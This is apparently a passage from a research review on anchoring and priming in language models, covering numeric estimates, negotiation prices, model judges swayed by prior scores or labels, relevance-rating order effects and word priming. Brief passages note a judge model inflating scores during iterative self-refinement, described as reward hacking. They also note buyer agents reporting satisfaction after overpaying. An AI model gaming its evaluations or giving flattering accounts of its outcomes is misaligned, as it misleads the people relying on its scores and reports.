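The SynAnchors results are compatible with a mixture of that kind. In 10 of the 11 models, the average index on comparison questions is within 0.04 of the share of questions counted as anchored. For GPT-4o, for example, the index is 0.340 and the share is 36.7 percent. The two figures would match in this way if every question had an index of either 0 or 1, although other combinations could produce the same match. A user could correct for a steady 40 percent pull, but not for a model that is sometimes unaffected by the number and sometimes copies it, unless the user could tell which questions the model couldn't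 answer on its own.

### Why the results disagree

Differences in what the models knew account for much of the disagreement. Huang and colleagues chose questions that the models of the time could not answer, and found widespread anchoring. By late 2026, some newer models could answer so many of the same questions that Jhang had to drop their tests. An experiment on gpt-oss-120b would have found almost no anchoring if it used only well-known facts, and almost total anchoring if it used only invented quantities.

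The anchors also differ in their stated source and in how believable they are. Jhang's numbers are always within a factor of 1.5 of the truth, so a model with a vague idea of the answer has no obvious reason to reject them. The slot machine's 114 is many times the weight in kilograms of any pelican. Lou and Sun presented their hints as true. According to Jhang, *AnchorBench* (Borjigin, Hermann and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark presented at the Conference on Language Modeling, separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones and introduces them through different parts of the prompt. The separation matters because an average over both kinds would mix reasonable use of evidence with plain error.

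Even similar models can therefore get very different scores. Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model about the size of Qwen3-8B, had an average index of 0.463 on the SynAnchors comparison questions, about half Qwen3-8B's score in Jhang's experiment. This difference is weak evidence that the newer model is more prone to anchoring, because the two experiments share only some of their questions, set their anchors differently and use different formulas for the index. Huang and colleagues also asked for the comparison and the estimate in separate turns, whereas Jhang asked for both in one reply.

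GPT-3 showed no effect in 2023, GPT-4 and GPT-4o followed hints in 2024, and GPT-6.1 Sol had a small anchoring index in 2026. These results don't form a trend, because the task changed each time. The small index for GPT-6.1 Sol is also weak evidence of resistance, since the model knew too many of the answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 provides better evidence. It knew few enough of the answers for its tests to remain usable, and random numbers still had little effect on it.

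There is some evidence that another recent Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, is susceptible to anchoring. *Value Leakage* (2026) tests whether a model's values influence its estimates. It frames questions as bets in which an answer on one side of a stated threshold leads to a good outcome, such as a donation. One check used thresholds at the 20th and 80th percentiles instead of the median. At a high reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 usually gave much higher answers with the higher threshold, even when an answer below the threshold led to the good outcome in both cases. *Value Leakage* describes this as strong anchoring.

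The bet itself could also explain this result, though. If answers below the threshold are good, a model that favours the good outcome has to give a low answer to get under the 20th percentile but can give a fairly high one and still be under the 80th. Its answers would then rise with the threshold even if the number had no anchoring effect. The threshold is also part of the question, so the model can't disregard it as it could a number from a slot machine.

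## How far do numbers move prices and willingness to pay?

An arbitrary number has sometimes tripled the price people would pay for an ordinary product and sometimes had no effect. Most price experiments on language models instead use an offer from someone the model is bargaining with. These offers affect the prices that models agree to, but a sensible buyer would also respond to them.

### Social security numbers and the price of a keyboard

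Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 MBA students at MIT six products, including a cordless keyboard, two wines and a box of Belgian chocolates. The average shop price was about $70. For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then gave their willingness to pay, the most they would pay for it.

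The students had a reason to answer honestly because each had a chance of buying one product. If the second answer counted, a random draw set the price, and the student bought the product only if that price was no higher than their stated maximum. Students therefore risked paying too much if they overstated their maximum and missing a good price if they understated it.

The fifth of students with the highest digits offered $55.64 on average for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest digits offered $16.09. For the other products, the top group offered two to slightly over three times as much as the bottom group. The correlations between digits and prices ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. If the digits were spread evenly, the two groups' average anchors were about $80 apart, which gives an anchoring index of roughly 0.49 for the keyboard and 0.14 for the chocolates.

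More than 95 percent of the students still valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and his co-authors call this combination of arbitrary prices and orderly relative values coherent arbitrariness. They explain it with an imaginary student whose number ends in 25. She would pay between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one. Since $25 falls inside both ranges, she might arbitrarily say yes or no to the ordinary bottle at that price. Once she has said yes, she has to value the rare bottle at more than $25. An economist who saw only her later answers would find them consistent and could mistake them for settled preferences.

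A second experiment used something with no market price. The researchers played a shrill 30-second sound to 132 people at MIT. They asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents, asked others the same question with 50 cents, and did not ask the rest. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept to hear it again. The averages were about 40 cents after the low anchor, 60 cents after the high one and 44 cents with no anchor. The index is again 0.49, and the high anchor accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between the two anchored groups. The experimenters supplied these anchors, so listeners could have taken them as a hint about the going rate. Ariely and colleagues reply that people who had just heard the sound already knew exactly what they were pricing.

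### Smaller effects in later experiments

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the first experiment with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and found almost no anchoring effect. A computer gave each student a random number from 0 to 99, which served as the price in the first question. Among 78 students who stated the most they would pay, the correlations between the random number and the amount stated were all close to zero. The group with the lowest numbers offered $30.70 for a cordless keyboard, and the group with the highest offered $28.31. The high-number group offered less than the low-number group for five of the six products.

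Another 79 students stated the lowest price at which they would sell. The correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, and only one, for a financial calculator, was statistically significant. A similar experiment with lotteries found no anchoring. The replications took place in a laboratory instead of a classroom, with undergraduates instead of MBA students and a slightly different set of products. Fudenberg and colleagues accept that these changes could explain the difference, but point out that the original effect would then not be very robust.

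The source of the number may also matter, since a social security number is less obviously random than a number from a computer's random generator. In the wine experiment described earlier, 316 people rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price of up to €9.90, said whether they would sell a bottle at that price, and then named their lowest selling price. Each extra euro in the rolled price went with an increase of about 2 cents in the lowest selling price, which is indistinguishable from zero.

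The team that ran the wine experiment also compared 19 sets of results from experiments with real payments. Anchors shifted prices when they were informative or when people could easily have thought they were, but not when they were openly random. The team counted social security numbers as anchors that people could have thought were informative, because about a third of the participants in one earlier experiment did. Only a few of the experiments used openly random anchors, so this pattern could change. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* also reports weaker or null effects when people have an incentive to answer well, as they did in these experiments.

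The wheel of fortune was just as openly random, but it did shift factual estimates. Irrelevant numbers may therefore shift prices less easily than they shift factual estimates, at least for familiar products.

### Direct tests on models are few

Few researchers appear to have given a language model the social security task, in which participants see an arbitrary number, say whether they would buy an item at that price, and then state the most they would pay. *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023) describes one of the closest early experiments, in which researchers asked for a quantity instead of a price. They told GPT-3.5 to think of a random number between 10 and 20, or between 100 and 200, and later to give the exact number of books that a man called John has in his house. They gave people nearly the same instructions. Takenami, Huang and colleagues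 (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, cite the experiment as evidence that GPT-3.5 anchors as people do. The experiment has the advantage of an irrelevant anchor, but it tests estimates of a fact, which don't involve anyone's tastes or money.

The SynAnchors items about preferences, bargaining and compensation could have provided evidence about prices, but the published scores combine them with the factual questions.

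A model has no money and no use for goods such as wine, so the meaning of its willingness to pay is unclear. If a market researcher uses the model to stand in for customers, it should answer as they would, including any anchoring. A model that ignored a social security number would then match Fudenberg's students better than Ariely's. If the model is shopping for someone who has given it a budget and a description of what they want, an arbitrary number should not change what it offers to pay.

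A test of coherent arbitrariness would also need to separate the arbitrary overall price level from the coherent relative prices. A model that prices both wines in one conversation has its first answer in context when it gives the second, so it could keep the two in order. In separate conversations, it would have no earlier answer to match. A shopping assistant could therefore give sensible relative prices within each conversation while the overall level changed from one conversation to the next.

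### Opening and final prices

Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, had GPT-4 bargain against a copy of itself in 100 games. The seller's cost was a random amount from 20 to 40 in an invented currency, and the buyer's valuation was one from 60 to 80. Neither side knew the other's figure. The seller always made the first offer, and games with higher opening prices tended strongly to end at higher final prices (rank correlation 0.716).

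Bianchi and colleagues read this as anchoring, but the seller chose its own opening price. A seller with a cost of 40 has reason to ask for more and hold out for more than a seller with a cost of 20, so opening and final prices would be correlated even if the opening price had no influence on the buyer. A high opening price may also indicate high costs, which gives the buyer good reason to take it into account.

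The same study found that both sides tended to make each new offer near the midpoint of the last two. This habit alone makes the final price move with the opening price. Suppose the seller asks for 60, the buyer offers 40, and they keep taking midpoints. The next offers are 50, 45 and 47.5, and the price settles near 46.7. If the seller opens at 75 instead and the buyer still offers 40, the price settles near 51.7. Raising the opening price by 15 raises the final price by 5, an index of one third, even though the buyer's opinion of the product is the same in both cases.

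Splitting the difference can lead a buyer to offer more than the asking price, which is clearly a mistake because an asking price gives no reason to exceed it. When the buyer's valuation was about ten times the seller's cost, the buyer answered the seller's opening price with a higher offer in 41 percent of trials, compared with 11 percent for an ordinary buyer. Telling the buyer to be self-interested did not significantly change this. In a further test, the researchers multiplied every amount in the game by the same constant, which leaves the bargaining problem unchanged. As the amounts grew, the product sold for a smaller share of the buyer's money. These results show that numbers can affect a negotiation without providing useful information, though neither result is an example of anchoring.

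Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, repeated the 100 games with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. These are the rank correlations between opening and final prices:

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
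| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The figures look higher than GPT-4's, but Ríos and co-authors calculated theirs differently. They rescaled both prices in each game so that 0 was the seller's cost and 1 the buyer's valuation, which can itself create a correlation. Suppose two games both open at 50 and end at 45, with a buyer who values the product at 70, but the seller's cost is 20 in one game and 40 in the other. On the new scale, the first game opens at 0.6 and ends at 0.5, while the second opens at 0.33 and ends at 0.17. The higher opening price now goes with the higher final price, although the actual prices were identical. The table is therefore poor evidence that newer models anchor more than GPT-4 did.

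A second result is less affected by this problem. With both models, the final price was usually close to the opening price, so buyers got little or no reduction. This is weak bargaining, but the buyer could still make a profit of 10 to 30 on a product priced at 50. The result also doesn't show that the opening price changed the buyer's estimate of a fair price.

Ríos and colleagues were surprised that the correlation in Claude rose with temperature, since more random sampling should add noise. One possible reason is that a higher temperature also makes the opening prices more varied, which makes a relationship easier to detect.

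Sellers' opening prices tended to cluster. Sellers with costs anywhere between 20 and 40 repeatedly asked for 50 or another multiple of 5. Ríos and co-authors call this semantic anchoring, but no earlier number or related word in the prompt pulls the price toward 50. It is better described as a preference for round numbers. This preference puts the seller at a disadvantage, because a buyer who notices it can predict the opening price.

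*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) also found that higher opening prices from the seller generally led to higher final prices. Some smaller models went back on their own offers. GPT-4o-mini, for example, would offer one price as the buyer and then a lower one, whereas human buyers normally raise their offers to reach a deal.

A better test would keep the costs and valuations fixed and change only the opening price. Bianchi and colleagues' software lets researchers reload a saved game, edit it and run it again. They used this kind of control in a different game, about dividing a sum of money, to give GPT-4 every possible offer in turn. The same method would work for opening prices, and telling the buyer that a random-number generator had chosen the price would make it an irrelevant anchor.

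### Sellers told to open high

Takenami and colleagues came closer to such a test by instructing some sellers to start above their target price. They took 161 items from a dataset of online bargaining and ran two negotiations per item in each condition, or 322 per condition. Sellers had no instruction about their opening price in the first condition and were told to open high in the other two. In the third condition, the buyer also knew about the tactic. Each model bargained against a copy of itself.

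They scored the buyer 1 if it paid its target price and 0 if it paid its limit, the highest price it should accept. They set the limit 70 percent of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's and did not reveal it to the models. A negative score means the buyer paid more than the limit. The last column below converts the change in score into the rise in price, as a share of the gap between the two targets.

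| Model | No instruction | Seller opens high | Buyer knows the tactic | Rise in price when the seller opens high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | −0.41 | −0.35 | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 0.20 | −0.34 | −0.21 | 38% |
| Llama 3 | 0.42 | −0.21 | −0.02 | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.02 | −0.39 | −0.19 | 29% |

All the differences between conditions were statistically significant. If a seller hoped to rent out an apartment for $2,550 and the buyer hoped to pay $1,530, the average effect in GPT-4o would raise the price by about $265. Telling the buyer about the tactic recovered only a sixth of the loss in GPT-4o and about half in Qwen2.5.

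Because the researchers controlled the instruction, the seller's costs can't explain the higher prices. But the instruction may have changed more than the opening price. In one pair of negotiations over the apartment, the uninstructed seller opened at $2,550 and settled at $2,150, while the instructed seller opened at $2,750 and settled at $2,450. The opening price was $200 higher and the final price $300 higher, which gives an anchoring index of 1.5. A single pair could differ by chance, especially as the researchers also gave the agents randomly chosen personalities, but the result would fit a seller who was told to aim high and also bargained harder afterward. The experiment measures the effect of the whole tactic, which includes more than the buyer's response to the opening price.

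After each negotiation, the models answered a 16-item questionnaire about their satisfaction. GPT-4o buyers reported slightly more satisfaction when the seller had opened high, and in 32 of 50 cases examined more closely, the buyer reported being happier with the higher price. Takenami and co-authors suggest that a buyer who talks a seller down from a high opening counts it as a success, as people sometimes do. A model's questionnaire answers may not reflect anything like satisfaction, but someone who relied on an agent's account of a purchase could miss that it had overpaid.

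Buyers can use the same tactic. Takenami and colleagues report that buyers in an earlier simulation by Xia and colleagues got lower prices when they opened low, at a fixed multiple of their target.

### Buyers that reason before answering

The same study tested whether reasoning models make better buyers by measuring how much the buyer's score fell when the seller opened with a high price. It kept the seller the same and compared two pairs of models as buyers: GPT-4o with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and Qwen2.5 with QwQ, a reasoning model developed from Qwen2.5.

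Without a warning about the tactic, o1's score fell by 0.40 and GPT-4o's by 0.38, so reasoning gave no protection. With a warning, they fell by 0.20 and 0.32, a significant difference. QwQ's score fell less than Qwen2.5's in both cases. Without a warning, QwQ's fell by 0.26 and Qwen2.5's by 0.41. With one, QwQ's did not fall and Qwen2.5's fell by 0.20. Takenami and co-authors conclude that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring, but the o1 result supports this only when the buyer has been warned.

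The reasoning models were also better bargainers in general. When the seller had no instructions, o1 scored 0.21 against GPT-4o's −0.04, and QwQ scored 0.29 against 0.00 for Qwen2.5. The study also found that o1 got a lower price than GPT-4o in 35 of 50 cases where the seller made the same high opening offer to a forewarned buyer. In one, GPT-4o rented the apartment for $2,400 and o1 for $1,950. But o1 also pays less when the seller uses no special tactic, so these lower prices don't show that the high opening affected it less. It is fairer to compare each model with its own baseline, and on that measure only QwQ provides evidence that reasoning helps a buyer who hasn't been warned.

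## Do earlier scores pull later ratings?

An earlier score can change a later one, though not always by pulling it closer. When a prompt listed a low score for a previous attempt, most models graded the current text lower. But when models rated a list of documents in one reply, highly relevant material at the start of the list usually led to lower ratings for the rest.

### How an old score reaches a model judge

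A model judge is a language model that scores texts. Its prompt usually contains the original task, the answer to grade and a rubric that defines each score. Developers use judges to compare models, filter content and decide whether a draft needs more work.

Suppose a draft needs 4 out of 5 to pass and a judge model gives it 3.2. A writing model revises the draft, and the judge grades the new version. If the software keeps a log of attempts, the 3.2 may be in the judge's prompt. A judge that grades many texts in one conversation also has its earlier scores in its context, and some systems give the judge a label from a previous model.

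*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) found that a judge with earlier editing rounds in its context scored the edited essays much higher than people did, while a judge without that context gave scores close to the human ones.

### Eight judges and a log of attempts

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) found a shift in the other direction. The researchers tested eight judges on 20 texts, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. GPT-5.2 wrote the texts to be competent but not exceptional, and the judges graded them from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

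The judge models scored each text under three conditions. With no history, the prompt contained only the task, the answer and the rubric. With revision framing, it also described the answer as a revision. With full metadata, it added an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score, which the researchers drew at random from below the pass mark. They made 100 calls for each combination of model, text, condition and temperature (four settings), for a total of 192,000 calls, of which 185,271 gave usable scores.

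The table compares results with the full metadata to results with no history. The standardized shift is the difference in scores divided by their typical spread. The last column gives the percentage-point change in the share of answers that passed.

| Model | Shift in score | 95% interval | Standardized shift | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
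| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

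Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with the full metadata. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, whose interval includes zero. The intervals for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B barely exclude zero, and a shift of 0.025 points on a five-point scale would rarely matter. The intervals come from resampling the 20 texts, not the individual calls.

Llama-3.2-3B's scores moved by only a quarter of a point, but it had the largest standardized shift because its scores varied little. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores moved the most in absolute terms, by 0.706 points, though the wide interval shows that the effect differed a lot from text to text. A developer who uses a model's scores to decide which texts pass would care more about the pass rate, which fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 3 for Llama-3.2-3B.

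The average shift also varied by kind of text, from −0.05 for code review to about −0.3 for each of the other three categories.

### Was it the number?

Besides the prior score, the full metadata added an attempt count and changed the prompt's layout, so Kapetanovic and colleagues don't attribute the effect to that score alone. Other work suggests such details can matter. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores shift with the order of the rubric and the labels used for the scores. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) lists a separate bias in which a score depends on whether the judge sees an answer as original or refined.

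One closer test roughly shows how much the revision framing contributed. On a creative-writing task the researchers picked for its strong effect, GPT-4.1's average score was 5.00 with no history, 4.80 with revision framing and 4.36 with the full metadata. Nearly a third of the fall therefore occurred without any prior score in the prompt.

Kapetanovic and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's response in the creative-writing test as threshold-like, meaning that the presence of the metadata matters much more than the value in it. They looked at the probability of the first digit of the model's score. With no history, "5" had a probability of 93 percent. With the full metadata, "4" had almost all the probability, whatever the prior score was. If the number itself had pulled the rating, a prior score of 1.0 should have lowered it more than one of 3.9.

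That conclusion may be too strong even for GPT-4.1. A 4.2 and a 4.5 have the same first digit, and an average of 4.36 means the judge was using decimals. On a summarization task, the same model's score rose by about 0.27 points for each extra point in the prior score, equivalent to an anchoring index of 0.27, so the prior score's value clearly mattered there.

A judge can also react to a claim and ignore the figure in it. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) describes a test that adds a line to the judge's prompt giving the percentage of people who prefer one of two answers. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) reports a similar test, in which changing the figure to 0 percent had little effect on Vicuna, an early open model. Vicuna apparently responded to the statement that people preferred the answer.

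The prior scores in the August 2026 study were also all below the pass mark. A judge that became stricter after learning of a failed attempt would have produced much the same results as one that anchored on the number. Testing prior scores of 4.8 would help separate the two explanations, since anchoring should then raise the rating of a middling text. The researchers did check whether scores fell only because they started near the top of the scale. They looked at 60 combinations of model and text with a starting average between 3.0 and 4.5. Scores still fell in 50 of them, and the average drop across all 60 was 0.23 points.

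### Earlier labels

The same study also tested category labels, using 441 items from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labeled each item compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an older classifier had mislabeled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 percent of these errors when it saw no history and 11.3 percent when the metadata included the classifier's wrong label. Mentioning a revision without giving the label made almost no difference (23.0 percent), so the label is the more likely cause of the drop here.

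For the 219 items the classifier got right, the researchers put a randomly chosen wrong label in the metadata. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3 to 68.5 percent. Of the 167 items it had labeled correctly with no history, it switched 17 to the wrong label given in the prompt.

These errors don't prove that GPT-4.1 was wrong to use the labels. With no history, it was right on 48 of the first group and 167 of the second, or 49 percent overall, which made it about as reliable as the old classifier, which had been right on 50 percent. Every label in the experiment was wrong, so using one could only do harm. In normal operation, about half the labels would be right, and some would presumably correct GPT-4.1's mistakes.

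### Counting errors to order

A number in the prompt can have a much stronger effect when it is presented as the answer. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to list the grammatical errors in 123 short passages by learners of English. One prompt gave an exact error count that was two higher than the human annotators' count, and another gave one that was two lower.

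The two stated counts differed by four errors, and the counts reported by GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted by 3.28 to 3.74, an anchoring index of 0.82 to 0.94. Those from two Gemini models shifted by only 0.14 and 0.21. Yang doesn't take the small shifts as evidence that these two models resist anchoring, because they reported two to three errors too few in every condition and may simply tend to list few.

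In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found only one, the word "theirselves", when the prompt gave no number. When told there were six, it listed that error and five false ones, including four nonexistent spaces before punctuation marks. Low numbers caused models to leave things out. In another passage with four errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 listed 11 problems when given no number and two when told to expect two.

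The prompt presented the count as a fact and asked for all the errors, so a model could have treated the count as an instruction. Yang's design can't separate this from anchoring, and the number is also an informative anchor. An inflated count even made GPT-5.4's totals more accurate. The model reported 7.3 errors too many on average without a number, but exactly two too many with the inflated count.

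The experiment is more useful as a warning against scoring a model only on how many errors it lists. If a passage has four errors and the model lists four things that aren't errors, it still gets a perfect score. In a follow-up with 83 passages, telling the model the true number of errors raised this count-based score by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a score based on the actual corrections rose by 0.04.

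### Ratings that move away from earlier ones

Search engineers use models to label how relevant documents are to a query, often with many documents in one prompt. In *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the first documents in a batch affect how a model rates the later ones. They used passages from a public test collection built for TREC, a series of search-engine evaluations. Human assessors had already rated the passages' relevance from 0 to 3. Each batch opened with four or eight passages that the assessors had rated either all 3 or all 0. The same passages followed in both cases, and the assessors had rated them 2.

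For the query about how long a flea's life cycle is, GPT-4 gave the later passages an average score of 0.88 after a relevant opening and 1.74 after an irrelevant one. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2-13B showed the same pattern overall at every batch length. Human assessors also show this effect, known as threshold priming. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) found that people who saw the largest items first gave lower scores to later ones, and attributed this to their adjusting their scale to what they had already seen.

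The ratings move away from the earlier ones, which is the opposite of an anchoring effect. This pattern didn't always hold. On a query about Medicare, GPT-4 gave higher ratings after a relevant opening in the shorter batches. Llama-2-70B did so on average in the longest batches, although that difference was barely significant. Because the model writes all its ratings in one reply, the experiment can't show whether the earlier passages or the model's own ratings of them caused the shift.

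Rating documents relative to their neighbors does little harm when ranking a single batch, but it makes scores from different batches hard to compare. Neighbors can also improve accuracy. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) had eight models classify tweets in batches of various sizes. For most models, accuracy was stable up to 100 tweets per prompt, and for several it rose in larger batches, possibly because the other tweets showed the boundaries between categories. A batch that starts with eight documents of the same extreme rating is a harsher test than most real batches would be.

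Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, tested a long grading conversation, which is closer to ordinary use. They had Grok-4.1-Fast grade 50 student reports, either separately or in one running conversation, and the grades differed significantly (p < 0.001). Of the reports with low human grades, 42 percent fell in the model's bottom fifth with separate grading, compared with 33 or 25 percent with a history, depending on the order. These percentages fit a group of only 12 low-grade reports, of which the model caught five, four and three, so they are weak evidence that separate grading is more accurate.

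### Assigning the model a personality

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce threshold priming by telling the model to imitate a particular personality. Psychologists have linked some personality traits, such as openness, to smaller cognitive biases in people. The researchers had a model write instructions for ten personalities, one high and one low on each of the "Big Five" traits, and tested them on 49 queries from the 2021 and 2022 TREC collections. They measured the gap between the ratings later passages received when a batch opened with relevant passages and when it opened with irrelevant ones, and counted how often this gap was smaller than with no personality. The eight setups varied in batch length and in the true relevance of the later passages.

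| Personality | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low neuroticism | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Low conscientiousness | 3 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| High openness | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| High agreeableness | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Only low neuroticism reduced the gap in most setups for all three models. The best personality also varied with the type of query. The traits themselves were probably not responsible. In Llama-3-8B, high neuroticism reduced the gap in all eight setups and low neuroticism in six, while high openness reduced it in seven and low openness in six. Since opposite personalities both helped, the extra text may have caused the reduction, but the experiment did not include neutral text of similar length for comparison.

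The counts also don't show how much the gap shrank, and the researchers didn't test whether the ratings were accurate. A personality that led the model to give every document a 2 would remove the gap completely and make the ratings useless.

### When an earlier score is evidence

A prior score can be good evidence if it comes from a reliable grader and is for the same text. Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, gave models the 1-to-4 scores that specialist reviewers had assigned to 98 health research papers. The models' agreement with the specialists rose in all seven settings, and for the largest model, Llama-3.1-405B, it rose from 64 to 84 percent.

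When Preiss and Yang supplied each of the four possible scores in turn, the final score matched the supplied one 31.9 percent of the time. They conclude that the models don't simply copy. A model that ignored the supplied scores would still match one of the four for each paper, or 25 percent. The overall pull was therefore modest, and the models may have given more weight to believable scores than to extreme ones. When guidance corrected a score that had been too low, the new written review also usually contained more praise and less criticism, so a persuasive rationale doesn't prove that a judge reached its score independently.

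Even a reliable earlier score does harm if the second rating is meant to be an independent check. Suppose the first judge gives 3 and the second would give 4 on its own. If the second sees the 3 and moves halfway toward it, the average falls from 3.5 to 3.25, and the judges appear to agree more than they do. Human labels can have the same problem. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), annotators' agreement with a model rose from 44 to 72 percent when they saw its suggestions first.

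Models and people have less reason to defer to their own previous answers, which add little that a fresh reading wouldn't provide. Yet in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), models that received advice changed their answer 17 percent of the time when they could see their first answer and 33 percent of the time when it was hidden. People don't necessarily show this reluctance. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) gave reviewers a paper with a broken animated figure, then showed them the working version and let them revise their scores. Their revised scores didn't differ significantly from those of reviewers who had seen the working figure from the start.

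In a revision loop, the old score belongs to an earlier draft, so it is weak evidence of whether the new one is good enough. But the judges in the August 2026 study had no information showing that the prior scores were random, and a sensible human grader might also have taken them seriously. A fairer test of irrationality would attribute the same number to a previous judge in one prompt and to a random-number generator in another, as Jhang did with factual questions. It would also need high and low scores, and a control prompt with an unrelated number, such as a ticket ID, in the same place. If a judge's ratings moved just as far toward the number when it was described as random, the judge could not be treating it as evidence.

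## Do related words and topics carry over into later answers?

Words and themes from early in a prompt often reappear in what a model writes next, but there is less evidence that they change its preferences. In the most direct test, neutral passages about a topic shifted models' choices by less than 8 percentage points on average, while passages favoring one option had a much larger effect.

### Priming without reaction times

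Psychologists measure word priming by how quickly people respond. A model's response time depends on the length of the text, not on what the words mean, so researchers use other measures. They can check whether the model gives "lime" a higher probability after "lemon" than after "tourist", or they can ask the model for an associated word and count how many answers fit the prime.

Probabilities also respond to details unrelated to meaning. In *Overlap in meaning is a stronger predictor of semantic activation in GPT-3*, Digutsch and Kosinski (2023) report that changing "car race" to "car-race" made "race" about 40 times more probable, raising its log-probability from −10.27 to −6.52. They therefore compared embeddings instead, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. The similarity was 0.35 between "lime" and "lemon" and −0.03 between "tourist" and "lemon". This shows that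 the model represents related words as similar, but not that reading one changes its response to the other.

Shaki and colleagues found priming in GPT-3, but no anchoring. They took 300 target words from the Semantic Priming Project and asked the model whether each sequence of letters could form a word. To make the question harder, they put 5, 10 or 15 spaces between the letters. They measured confidence as the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

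The result depended on how the prompt introduced the prime. When the prompt first stated that the prime was a word, average confidence for four-letter targets was 0.56 after an unrelated prime and 0.76 after a related one. When the prime was the answer to an earlier question, the figures were 0.78 and 0.85. When the prime stood alone before the question, related primes didn't raise confidence, and for four-letter targets they lowered it from 0.79 to 0.74.

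The experiment had no condition without a prime, so it can't show whether related words helped or unrelated words interfered. The 0.56 is far below the 0.79 that unrelated primes produced when they appeared alone, which suggests that interference explains at least part of the difference.

Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, gave early versions of ChatGPT and Vicuna a set of sentences, then asked for a word associated with each of 39 ambiguous words. For example, one sentence described a man accepting a "post" in an accountancy firm. A control version used "job" instead, and a third condition left the sentence out.

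| Model | Same word in the sentence | Synonym in the sentence | No sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 53% | 38% | 33% |
| Vicuna | 32% | 19% | 15% |

Each percentage is the share of answers that fit the primed meaning, such as "work" for "post". The synonym made no significant difference in either model, so the topic of the sentence had little effect unless the ambiguous word itself appeared. Using a word's most recent meaning is also sensible, because words usually keep the same meaning within a conversation.

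### Repeating a word

The most detailed study of repetition, Ren and Wang's *Automatic or Controlled?* (August 2026), tested seven base models and eight instruction-tuned ones with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. In one experiment, the models completed sentences such as "James had to see his doctor about his ___". The target word for this sentence was "rash", which only 9 percent of people had given. Each of 21 target words was the intended answer to four different sentences, separated by one, three or seven unrelated sentences.

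From the target's first appearance to its fourth, its log-probability rose by 2.11 to 4.12 in the base models and by 0.61 to 1.85 in the instruction-tuned ones. If these are natural logarithms, the word typically became about 8 to 62 times more probable in base models and 2 to 6 times more probable in tuned ones.

The number of sentences in between did not significantly change the effect in any base model. The effect weakened with distance in all eight tuned models, and the decline remained significant in six of them after Ren and Wang corrected for the number of tests.

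A second experiment asked the models to sort 182 nouns into living and nonliving things, again with four appearances of each. It measured the gap between the log-probabilities of the right and wrong labels, and how much that gap grew. Qwen 2.5, the only family tested at several sizes, gave these results:

| Parameters | Base, sentences | Tuned, sentences | Base, sorting | Tuned, sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
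| 1.5 billion | 2.11 | 1.78 | 5.18 | 3.78 |
| 3 billion | 2.42 | 1.32 | 5.59 | 3.31 |
| 7 billion | 2.78 | 1.14 | 5.52 | 2.31 |
| 14 billion | 2.95 | 0.61 | 5.32 | −4.14 |

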